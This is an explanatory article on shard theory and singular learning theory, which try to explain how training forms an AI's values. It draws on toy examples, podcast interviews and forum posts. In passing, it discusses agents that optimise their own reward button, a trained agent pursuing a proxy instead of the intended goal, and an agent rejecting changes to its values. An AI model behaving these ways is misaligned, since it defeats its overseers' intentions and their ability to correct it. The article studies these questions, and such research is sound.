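# Shard theory and singular learning theory on how training forms an AI's values

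## How training changes a network, and why its values are in question

Shard theory and singular learning theory are two research programmes that try to explain how a neural network acquires its dispositions during training. Shard theory started in 2022 as a series of forum posts about how people, and perhaps machines, come to care about things. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than twenty years. A small group of researchers now applies it to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Both programmes matter to alignment because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Developers choose data, rewards and a training procedure, and then find out how the trained system behaves.

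We can start with a minimal definition of a "value" as a learned internal influence that steers a system's choices towards some outcomes. A system can have values in this sense without having feelings or a goal written out anywhere inside it.

### Weights, loss and reward

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026). Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text.

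The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · (slope of the loss at w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which multiplies its input, and is trained on one example with input 2 and correct output 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and w starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3. For large networks, engineers compute the slopes on a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps noisy. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

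Each training step depends on the network's current weights. It doesn't change any weight that currently has no effect on the loss for the examples in the batch. So what a network already computes affects what it learns next.

For a system that acts, the relevant function is its policy, which takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. For example, a chess network given a position might put 60% on one move and 40% on another. In reinforcement learning, developers score the actions with a number, the reward, and adjust the policy to get more of it. Suppose one weight θ sets the probability of turning right, and at θ = 0 that probability is 50%. The system turns right and the reward is 1. The update raises θ in proportion to the reward, and with a step size of 1 the probability of turning right rises to about 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 73%, and a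 reward of 0 would have left it at 50%.

In this scheme, the reward multiplies the step, and the network need not receive it as an input. The gradient determines what the reward strengthens by identifying which weights contributed to the action. Researchers call this credit assignment, and shard theory relies on it heavily.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in training on a fixed dataset, the model's actions affect the data that shape it, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). For example, a robot that never turns left collects no data about what is to its left.

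### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Singular learning theory starts from a different picture of learning, Bayesian inference, which has no training steps. A Bayesian begins with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. Suppose a die is either fair or loaded to show a six half the time, and the prior probability that it is fair is 90%. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. For a single six, it is one in six if the die is fair and one in two if it is loaded. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the posterior. The posterior probability that the die is fair is 75% after one six and 50% after two.

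The hypotheses can just as well be settings of a network's weights. If ℓ(w) is the average loss of the setting w on n examples, and the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, then

posterior at w ∝ prior at w × exp(−n · ℓ(w))

If one setting of the weights has an average loss 0.1 higher than another's on 100 examples, the data reduce its probability relative to the other by a factor of about 22,000. If their losses are exactly equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. The posterior probability of a region of weights is the sum over all the settings inside it, so a kind of solution can be more probable because it fits better or because many more settings implement it. How this trade-off works is the core of Watanabe's theory.

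Real networks learn by SGD, and nobody computes this posterior for them exactly. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, explains the difference in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He says a deep-learning engineer uses "learning process" to mean training by SGD, while a Bayesian uses it to mean changing one's opinion about the weights as more data arrive. When he spoke, applying a prediction from one to the other was a guess to test by experiment. Levine likewise cautions in 2026 that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but that whether its geometry also predicts where gradient descent ends up is a central open question.

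### Two rules that fit the same training

In an invented example, a robot faces a blue bin and a grey bin and must carry parcels to the blue one. In every training episode, the blue bin happens to be on the left. The robot's network computes a score, a·x + b, where x is +1 if the blue bin is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The robot goes left when the score is positive and right when it is negative. Two settings of the weights, a and b, illustrate the difficulty.

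| Weights | Score in training | Score with the bins swapped | What the robot does after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 | 4 | −4 | Goes right, to the blue bin |
| a = 0, b = 4 | 4 | 4 | Goes left, to the grey bin |

One setting amounts to the rule "go to the blue bin" and the other to "go left". They have exactly the same loss, because the training episodes test only the sum a + b. But a is a pull towards blue and b is a pull towards the left, so the two robots have different values in the thin sense above.

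In this toy case, the starting weights determine which robot training produces. The slopes for a and b are equal in every episode, so each gradient step moves both weights by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. If a was even slightly larger than b before training, the trained robot goes to the blue bin after a swap; if b was larger, it goes left. More episodes of the same kind would not change this. A Bayesian whose prior treats a and b alike would assign equal posterior probability to robots that go right after the swap and robots that go left.

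The result changes if the designers code the bin's position as ±2 instead of ±1. Each step then moves a twice as far as b, and with a loss that keeps rewarding larger scores, the blue-bin rule wins from any starting point if training runs long enough. Levine states the general result for a similar problem: when the policy is linear, the outcome depends on how the input is encoded, not on the starting weights. The robot with ±1 is the tied case, where the encoding favors neither rule. Levine lists the problem as open for ordinary non-linear networks of finite width, even those only two units wide.

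Swapping the bins in some training episodes fixes this, because on a swapped episode the correct answer pushes a up and b down. But this fix depends on someone having already thought of the rule "go left". A large network trained on text or on thousands of tasks could learn any of a vast number of unintended rules, and nobody has a list of them.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as a training procedure being able to return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper documents cases in medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields where such predictors behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats underspecification more like a count of the ways to fit the data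 that give different predictions outside the training distribution. The held-out test, the standard check on a trained model, cannot tell these predictors apart because its examples come from the same source as the training set, so a robot that has learned "go left" passes it.

The best-known case with a trained agent is much like the bins. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin, which during training they only ever placed at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got through the level skillfully, but it ran to the right instead of to the coin. Levine retells this case and describes a cleaner one from mathematics. Networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group (a set with one well-behaved operation, such as addition on a clock face) build their answer from a few of the group's basic symmetry patterns. The patterns they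 use vary from one random start to the next.

Fitting the training data better is unlikely to solve this problem. Large networks can reach zero training error even on labels that are pure noise, so a perfect score shows only that the network found some way to produce the right outputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that differences in behaviour outside training come from differences in the algorithms inside the network, and that anyone who cares about how it behaves in new situations has to study those algorithms. This is clearly true of the two robots, because we can see the difference between them in a and b, but such differences are hard to find in a network with billions of weights.

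Researchers in both programmes ask what in the training history determines which disposition a network ends up with. The robot example suggests several candidates, including the data, the encoding and the starting weights. Shard theorists look for the answer in which computations were active when reward arrived. In singular learning theory, the answer lies in which solutions the data and the shape of the weight space jointly favour.

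### Where the two programmes came from

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the first programme in *Shard Theory*, a series that began on the forum LessWrong in July of that year. Quintin Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and their co-authors were Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Several of the posts are as much about people as machines. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, CHAI's short notice of the central essay, gives the essay's example of a friend's smile. When the friend smiles, the brain's reward system fires and strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit. This builds up a "friendship-shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active when the friend is around. An overview from August 2022, also called *Shard Theory*, describes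 the aim more generally as explaining how the schedule of reinforcement relates to the values an agent learns.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP (2023), Pope gave two reasons for starting from people. The first was that if the plan is to align AI with human values, it helps to know what those values are. His stronger reason was that the safest way to reproduce something one does not fully understand is to reproduce the process that made it. He compared a photograph of a painting, which matches every pixel but misses the brushwork, with a copy by a human painter. This argument depends on the brain and a deep network learning in much the same way, which Pope believes and many others would dispute.

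Watanabe's singular learning theory grew out of a problem in statistics rather than worries about values. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption because their weights can often be changed without changing what they compute. Watanabe's theory doesn't need the assumption. He had neural networks in mind from the start, though most of the detailed theoretical work has been on simpler models.

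Murfet was an algebraic geometer when he first opened Watanabe's book. He decided that its claim could not be true and put it away, but later went back. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment, Murfet first answered that it had no use there. He said on AXRP that he changed his mind after reading more of the alignment literature, and that he sketched his first ideas in mid-2023. He thought the sudden changes that the theory predicts in Bayesian learning might help explain how structure forms inside networks, much as developmental biology studies how it forms in an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others developed the plan, and Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to it, announced itself that October. Its staff did not yet know whether they could estimate the theory's main quantities in realistically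 sized networks.

Work on singular learning theory was slower to address values. Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* raises the hope that developers could one day choose training data precisely enough to control a system's capabilities and values, much as materials scientists design a substance to order. That goal connects the programme to shard theory, which began with the question of how training forms values.

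Few texts directly compare shard theory and singular learning theory, which were not developed as rivals. Those that do mostly treat them as complementary. On the podcast AXRP, Pope used singular learning theory to support one of shard theory's background assumptions. He argued that if the data largely determine what a learning system tends towards, the differences in hardware between brains and networks matter less. Filan objected that people and networks learn from very different data, so by this argument they should turn out different. Pope partly agreed, but replied that models trained on text and models trained on images develop partly similar internal representations, and that blind and sighted people hold much the same values despite very different sensory input. The comparison with blind people is weaker evidence about machines than it looks, because blind and sighted people share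 nearly everything else, including the brain circuits that generate reward.

The forum post *My hopes for alignment* connects the two theories more closely than most. Its author hopes that singular learning theory will one day describe the "values-like-things" in both brains and AI models well enough to prove how far the two can drift apart. The main obstacle, according to the post, is that the theory then had very little to offer on reinforcement learning, the kind of training shard theory starts from.

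## Shard theory: how rewarded behaviour becomes a value

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions. This is stricter than the working definition above, because the influence must operate only in some situations and must come from what CHAI's notice of their essay calls reinforcement events. A shard is the learned computation that exerts the influence. It becomes active in contexts like those where reward strengthened it, so a friendship-shard affects what someone does with a free evening but not how they fill in a tax form. Philosophers would probably call this a desire. Someone who sincerely believes in giving to charity but never gives has at most a very weak charity-shard.

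Shards can influence which plans come to mind as well as which plan is chosen. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of getting someone's mother out of a burning building. People first think of a fire crew rescuing her and don't think of an explosion throwing her body clear, though that would also get her out. Pope declined to guess whether one shard can influence both steps or different shards specialise, because he saw no evidence either way.

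### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory starts with people, and its first assumption is that most of the cortex, the part of the brain that does most of our perceiving and planning, starts out close to random. When Filan put this to him, Pope added that the genome does specify how the cortical regions are laid out, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour. Outside the cortex, the genome hard-wires a few things, such as the heartbeat, flinching from pain and a tendency to look at faces.

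The second assumption is that the brain learns by prediction. It constantly guesses what it will see, hear and feel next, over several timescales, and adjusts itself when it guesses wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, and language models learn from text in much the same way. Through this learning, the brain builds a world model, a representation of its surroundings and of what leads to what.

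Third, the brain also does reinforcement learning, using reward circuits that the genome does specify. These circuits have to be simple, so they might respond to sugar on the tongue or to something shaped like a smile. Things that reliably come before a reward can become rewarding too, which is why a dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat will eventually work just to hear the sound.

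These assumptions imply that the genome can't contain a circuit that detects thoughts about death and attaches fear to them, because a child learns the concept of death and nobody can predict which neurons will encode it. If people still reliably come to fear death and care about their friends, these values must mostly develop from crude rewards and ordinary experience.

Genetics looks like a problem for this view because twins who grow up apart still share many preferences. Pope accepts this finding, and his default guess for any trait is that genes and environment contribute about half each. But he thinks the genes act mainly through the reward circuits. Someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar, for example, will probably grow up liking sweets. Religiosity is harder to explain this way. Pope suggested that genes might set how rewarding a feeling of awe is, but his only evidence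 that a simple circuit could detect awe was that researchers could classify emotions from brain recordings somewhat better than chance.

An experiment on rats is harder for shard theory to explain. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although they had only had bad experiences with it. Reinforcement alone predicts that they would keep avoiding it. Pope and the researcher Steve Byrnes both explain the result by proposing that the genome hard-wires a predictor of salt in the mouth, which learns during the rat's life to respond to the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, another innate circuit makes whatever sets off the predictor attractive. This explanation fits the result, but it adds an innate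 way of steering learned knowledge to the simple version of the theory, which has only prediction and reward and can't explain the result by itself.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. Suppose some juice ends up in the baby's mouth by luck. The sugar sets off the reward circuits, and credit assignment strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing that led to the sip. After enough repetitions, the baby reflexively grabs a juice pouch when one is in front of it and drinks.

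Next, more situations come to trigger the behaviour. By now the baby has a rough world model, which can represent a pouch behind it. One day it happens to turn around, sees the pouch and reflexively grabs it. The reward strengthens both turning around and grabbing in situations where the baby's model places juice behind it. The overview *Shard Theory* gives a similar example with a lollipop. If a baby screams until the lollipop comes within reach, the reward strengthens both the screaming and the grabbing. Chains of actions like these turn one reflex into a shard with many parts.

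Planning develops last. By then the baby can predict what its own movements will do, because its brain has been learning to predict all along. A routine that chooses a movement because it will bring the pouch into view leads to more juice, so reward strengthens that routine too. Planning also has to settle conflicts, since a baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither. Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding. The juice-shard raises the chance of plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, while other shards raise the chance of other plans. Bidding is a metaphor, and their essay estimates that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

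Credit assignment in this account is imprecise. *Shard Theory* suggests that the brain might strengthen every computation that started in the thirty seconds before a reward. This rule would strengthen random twitches along with useful reaching, but twitches don't reliably come before rewards, so they never gain much strength. Anything that regularly accompanies reward will gain some strength if the learner can represent it. *Shard Theory* therefore predicts that a simple learner picks up many values at once, most of them proxies for whatever triggers the reward.

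Shards' dependence on context helps explain some odd behaviour in adults. Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. If they put one fixed value on Oreos and another on fitness, they could just weigh the two, and hiding the biscuits would be pointless. Pope's explanation is that thinking about one's health activates different shards from seeing an Oreo. The shards active during reflection favour plans that keep the Oreo out of sight, which keeps the Oreo-shard inactive. This explanation fits the habit well, but behavioural economists explain the same habit by preferences that change as a temptation gets closer, so the example doesn't show which theory is right.

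### What one reward does to a policy

In people, the details of credit assignment are guesswork. For a network trained by policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods, we have a formula:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here θ denotes the weights, α the step size, R the reward, ∇ the gradient, and π(action | observation) the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A negative reward makes the action less probable in that situation.

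Take a policy with two actions, grab and wait. A single number z, called the logit, sets the probability of grabbing:

π(grab) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0, the probability of grabbing is 0.50, and the slope of log π(grab), which is 1 − π(grab), is also 0.50. If the step size and the reward are both 1, one grab raises z to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, as in the earlier example of turning right. A second rewarded grab adds only 0.38 to z and raises the probability to 0.71. The steps keep shrinking because the slope falls as grabbing becomes more likely.

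Now suppose the policy has a separate logit for every situation, and the rewarded grab happens in the kitchen with a pouch in view. The probability of that grab doesn't depend on the logit for the garden, so the slope for the garden logit is zero and the logit doesn't change. The same is true of every other situation, so the policy learns only about the kitchen with a pouch in view.

Real networks compute features that many situations share. To imitate this, let z be the sum of two weights, one that counts whenever a pouch is in view and one for the room. All the weights start at 0. The same rewarded grab now raises both the pouch weight and the kitchen weight by 0.5, with these results:

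| Situation | Probability of grabbing, separate logits | Probability of grabbing, shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Pouch in the kitchen | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Pouch in the garden | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen, no pouch | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Garden, no pouch | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With shared features, the policy also becomes more likely to grab a pouch in the garden, where it has never grabbed one before. This is the simplest version of a shard spreading to new contexts. But the probability of grabbing at nothing in an empty kitchen rises by the same amount. If that grab earned a reward of 0, the weights would not change. If it earned −1, the kitchen weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.12 and the pouch weight would stay at 0.50. (Practical algorithms often subtract an average from the reward, so an unrewarded action counts as a bad one.) As with the robot and the two bins, whether this policy ends up with a juice-shard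 or a kitchen-shard depends on whether training ever puts it in a kitchen without juice.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a more natural example of shared features. If you already run from wolves, a single scare from a bear can teach you to run from large furry animals in general, because the update can build on a concept you have.

### Why reward need not become the goal

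Turner argues that a system trained on reward generally won't end up pursuing reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A reward-optimising cleaning robot, for example, would rather have its reward button pressed in a filthy room than clean the room and get no reward.

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "it would be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of these thoughts were about reward, so credit assignment does little to make you care about reward. It would do more if you had been thinking about how eating pizza activates your reward circuitry, and Turner accepts that people can become reward optimisers in this way.

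A person presses a button each time a cleaning robot puts trash in a bin, and the updates build up routines for recognising and carrying trash. Later the robot becomes able to work out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, that would strengthen button-pressing, but its trash-shards favour plans that end with the trash put away, and pressing the button doesn't put any away. The shards even count against pressing it, because a robot that had learned to press the button would put away less trash afterwards.

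Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward as for getting reward itself. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. This is his answer to the usual objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so we should expect agents that try to get it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce people who mainly care about doing so.

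The selection argument fails as a proof, but Turner's answer doesn't show that reward is an unlikely goal. As training covers more kinds of task, fewer things other than reward are common to all of them. Turner concedes something close to this. With a broad curriculum of mazes and sonnets, every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while each specialised skill would gain strength only from its own kind of task.

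Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they require the agent to explore everything. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. People who know what cocaine does can avoid trying it, in which case its reward never strengthens any of their behaviour.

In November 2022, Turner withdrew the essay's general claim that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before the reward. The robot with the bins shows how that claim can fail. In training, the robot's score for going left was a + b. If a is 0 and b is positive, a plays no part in the decision to go left, yet a reward for going left raises a exactly as much as b. So reward can build a computation that wasn't there. Reward still makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and changes the network's computations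 in the process.

In 2023 Turner also limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner agrees that reward is the target for AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches for the plan with the most reward. He thinks the main lessons carry over to learners that plan, but that the setup will affect which values they form. The restriction to model-free methods is a difficulty for shard theory as an account of people, who plan a great deal.

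### Objections and replies

Many machine-learning researchers find these ideas familiar. They already assume that a network is a collection of heuristics, and the claims about reward follow from the policy-gradient formula. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023) largely agrees. It says that policy gradients store up behaviours that earned reward in the past, and that the trained network doesn't search for reward when it acts. It also compares shard theory to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by conditioning. Shard theorists reject the comparison because their theory is about computations inside the learner, including thoughts. They have a weaker answer to the objection that the theory restates known mathematics, but a restatement can still correct a mistake. Turner, for example, writes that he did a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and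 still believed that trained agents try to maximise reward.

A related objection is that the word "shard" may add nothing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned partly by imitating human moves and had a network that estimated the value of a position. Shard theory seems to replace that network with a set of shards. But any neural network can respond differently in different contexts, so the theory may predict nothing beyond "the value function is a neural network".

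The best reply is to make a definite claim about structure. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* proposes that shards are loosely coupled subnetworks that each favour particular actions and compete at the network's output. This could be false in at least two ways. Most of the computation might happen on the input side, with competing interpretations of the scene and a single route from interpretation to action. Or the network might be one big circuit in which every reward slightly changes everything.

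When the essay appeared, the evidence on whether networks are modular was mixed. In a well-studied image-recognition network, the circuits that detect curves, fur and dogs were tightly intertwined. In language models, researchers had found more separable circuits for a few specific tasks. Hardly anyone had looked inside a large network trained by policy gradients, though researchers soon looked for cheese-seeking circuits in one that solved mazes. The modular reading is the one worth testing, because without it almost any set of values could result from some history of rewards.

 

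Another objection is that the theory leaves out top-down control. A person on a diet sees juice but reaches for water, and a bored student forces their attention back to the lecture. Neuroscientists distinguish a brain network that picks out striking things from another that directs attention according to a person's goals. People also acquire many goals through imitation and instruction. The example of the baby and the juice seems to cover only a small part of how people acquire and pursue goals.

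Pope said on AXRP that one's own state of mind can activate a shard, and that the shard can influence what one thinks next. For example, noticing yourself thinking rudely might activate a shard that pushes your thoughts elsewhere. Byrnes calls the underlying process "RL on thoughts". Pope compared it to attaching a small classifier to a language model's internal states and using the classifier's gradient to make the model write more cheerfully.

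Filan, a vegan, offered himself as a harder case, because abstract moral reasoning changes what he orders from a menu. Pope replied that this was unusual, and that people may learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which then extends their moral concern to animals. Pope may be right, but if any thought can activate a shard and any other thought can reward it, very little human behaviour could count against the theory. *Shard Theory* more readily acknowledges a problem, which is that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, even though crude reward circuits should have no access to that wisdom. The overview says that such unexplained cases might falsify the theory.

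Shard theory also doesn't explain how simple rules, such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", become sophisticated shards that bargain with one another. This is arguably the most important question, since a bundle of habits and a coherent planner are dangerous in different ways. Critics suggest treating heuristics and agents as two ends of a spectrum, and studying how simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals more consistently. For example, someone's concern for the people around them can grow into a utilitarian philosophy that governs many of their choices.

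The overview fills part of the gap with game theory. In its example, a student turns down a top law school because going there would make them more selfish. The selfish shard would gain strength there, so the other shards steer the student away while they still can. The overview argues that, with perfect bargaining, the shards together would behave roughly as if they maximised a single utility function, meaning one consistent ranking of all outcomes. Pope told Filan that he used to expect something similar but no longer does. To make every worthwhile trade, the shards would need to forecast all the contexts the agent will meet, and he thinks this would take far too much computation. The theory's supporters therefore disagree about where the process ends, and its developers accept that the gap is substantial.

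The last objection is that training may not produce the values we want an AI to have. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how developers might train an AI to value diamonds. They would set it a series of tasks, from walking to a diamond to solving hard mazes, and reward it at the end of each, when it was near a diamond. Sceptics reply that this training would not naturally produce a diamond-shard. The AI could just as well learn to seek glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Tasks that require hard thinking would also strengthen shards for understanding the world or saving memory. Once the AI could reflect on its conflicting shards, small differences in how it resolved the conflicts could decide which survived.

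Turner accepts that the agent may have other shards, as long as its diamond-shard is strong. He says that an agent devoted to a single quantity such as diamonds "seems extremely hard and anti-natural". He offers the story as a template, which he expects to work for some good design choices. An agent with a strong diamond-shard would reject changes to itself that lead to fewer diamonds, so the shard should survive reflection. *Shard Theory* makes a similar case for human values. Even if only a few of an AI's shards were human values, those shards could bargain for a share of the future, and a small share would still be enormous.

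Both replies depend on how shards bargain with each other, which nobody has yet worked out. Shards for planning or for gaining power might have an advantage in that bargaining, because they would be active whenever the agent reflects. Turner's argument also applies to whatever values training produced. If the AI were rewarded for glass as often as for diamonds, by the same reasoning it would keep a shard for things that glitter.

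## Singular learning theory: how data decides which solution is favoured

Shard theory explains a network's dispositions by what the network did and which of its actions earned reward. Singular learning theory leaves out that history. Its main result is a formula for how strongly the Bayesian posterior favours each kind of solution after n examples, regardless of their order.

### Why neural networks are singular

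A model is regular if it satisfies the classical assumption that different parameter settings give different predictions, and if any small change to the parameters also changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. A straight line fitted to points on a graph is a regular model, because every combination of slope and height gives a different line. A singular model breaks at least one of these conditions.

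A neural network can compute the same function with different weights. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If you double the weights going into such a unit and halve the weights coming out, the network still computes the same function. Murfet said on AXRP that symmetries of this kind are boring because they come with the architecture. He was more interested in freedoms that only some solutions have. For example, if a solution ignores a unit's output, the weights going into that unit can take any value. A solution that uses less of the network leaves more weights free to vary.

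Suppose, for example, that a network has two weights, multiplying its input by a and then by b, and that the correct output is always zero. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is a²b². This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two lines that cross at a = b = 0. A regular model with two weights might have the loss a² + b², which is zero only at that point.

Let both weights range from −1 to 1, and ask what share of this square has a loss below some small tolerance.

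| Tolerance | Share of the square, loss a² + b² | Share of the square, loss a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The singular model has far more settings that are nearly perfect, and their share shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 reduces the share by a factor of 100 in the regular model, but by a factor of only about 7 in the singular model.

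### Measuring the complexity of a solution

Watanabe's theory turns this rate of shrinking into a measure of complexity. Near a given solution, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε gets small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and m is the multiplicity. A lower LLC means that nearly-as-good weights are more plentiful, and the theory counts such a solution as simpler.

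For the regular loss a² + b², the volume is the area of a disc of radius √ε, so λ is 1. By the same reasoning, a regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. For a²b², λ is only 1/2. At a typical point on one of the two lines, such as a = 0.5 and b = 0, only b affects the loss, so the model behaves there as if it had one weight. The crossing point also has λ = 1/2, and differs from the rest of the lines only in its multiplicity, which is 2 instead of 1.

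On AXRP, Murfet gave a rule for simple cases. If a network has ten weights and its loss near a solution is a sum of eight squares, the LLC is half of eight, or 4. The LLC equals half the number of weights in use in such cases, but not in more degenerate ones. A weight w that raises the loss by w⁴ can change a lot before the loss changes noticeably, and it adds 1/4 to the LLC instead of 1/2. The LLC also depends on the data, because the data determine which changes to the weights affect the loss.

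### The free energy formula

The posterior weight of a region is the sum, over all the settings inside it, of the prior times exp(−n · loss). We can estimate this sum in two steps. Let ℓ be the loss of the best setting in the region. Every setting there carries a factor of exp(−nℓ) or smaller. Settings whose loss exceeds ℓ by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the sum comes down to the volume of settings within about 1/n of the best, which is roughly (1/n)^λ. The posterior weight is then about exp(−nℓ) · n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the free energy:

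F ≈ n · ℓ + λ · log n

(Logarithms here are natural.) A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability, and a difference of 1 in free energy changes the odds between two regions by a factor of about 2.7. The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly, only doubling when the number of examples goes from a thousand to a million.

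The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) · log log n and adds terms that stay bounded as n grows, including the effect of the prior. In the a²b² example, the multiplicity favours the neighbourhood of the crossing point over other parts of the lines by a factor of about log n, which is 14 at a million examples, whereas a difference of 1/2 in λ would give a factor of 1,000. The preference for the crossing does not affect behaviour in this example, because every point on the two lines computes the same function.

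Watanabe's theorem also relates λ to prediction error. If some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly, a Bayesian's expected error on new data from that source is about λ/n after n training examples. With λ = 20 and 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.002. The result applies only to new data from the same source, so it doesn't guarantee how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

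### When the favoured solution changes

Now compare two solutions. One is simple and fits slightly worse, and the other is complex and fits better. Write Δloss for the simple solution's extra loss and Δλ for the complex solution's extra LLC. The simple one has the lower free energy as long as

n · Δloss < Δλ · log n

and dividing both sides gives the switching rule. The favoured solution changes when

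n / log n = Δλ / Δloss

If the LLCs are 20 and 120 and the loss gap is 0.1, the right-hand side is 100 / 0.1 = 1,000, and the switch comes near n = 9,100. A loss gap of 0.01 moves the switch to about n = 117,000. The table uses the first case.

| Examples | Simple solution's extra cost for fit | Complex solution's extra cost for complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 691 | Simple |
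| 9,000 | 900 | 910 | Simple, by about 36,000 to 1 |
| 9,200 | 920 | 913 | Complex, by about 1,500 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 990 | Complex |

Two hundred extra examples are enough to reverse overwhelming odds in favour of one solution over another. This reversal is a Bayesian phase transition. Researchers call the process internal model selection because the posterior moves between different kinds of solution inside a single network.

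The rule assumes that the smaller terms in the free energy are the same for both solutions. If they favoured the simple one by 50, the switch would come near 9,700 examples instead of 9,100. A difference of 50 could matter much more with a smaller Δλ or fewer examples.

If two solutions have exactly the same loss, there is no switch, and the simpler one is increasingly favoured as n grows. If their LLCs are also equal, the formula does not determine which is favoured. This is the case for the robot and its two bins, because both rules lie on the same line of equally good settings and have the same LLC.

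### What the theorem covers

Watanabe proved the free energy formula for Bayesian posteriors as the number of examples goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the loss is a very smooth (analytic) function of the weights and that it varies only a limited amount between examples. The examples must also be independent draws from a fixed source, a condition that reinforcement learning breaks. The switching rule goes a little beyond the theorem, since it applies the formula to a finite number of examples and ignores the smaller terms.

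No theorem yet justifies the much larger step from the posterior to SGD. The usual conjecture is that a network trained for t steps behaves like the posterior given n examples, where n grows with t. Levine points out that even the definitions need work. Training often slows down at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, but the LLC is defined only at a local minimum.

Researchers can still estimate an LLC for the weights that training reached. They take many small noisy gradient steps from those weights, with an added pull back towards them, and measure how much the loss rises on average. With the right scaling, each weight that matters in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to the estimate and each free weight adds nothing. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) calls the object sampled this way the network's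 local Bayesian model and lists half a dozen studies in which this approach was useful. But a local Bayesian model describes the place where training ended up, and it could describe that place very well even if SGD arrived there for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

### A small network that learns polygons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed comparison of the two kinds of transition. It studies a network trained to reconstruct six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, after compressing them into two hidden units. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in many solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

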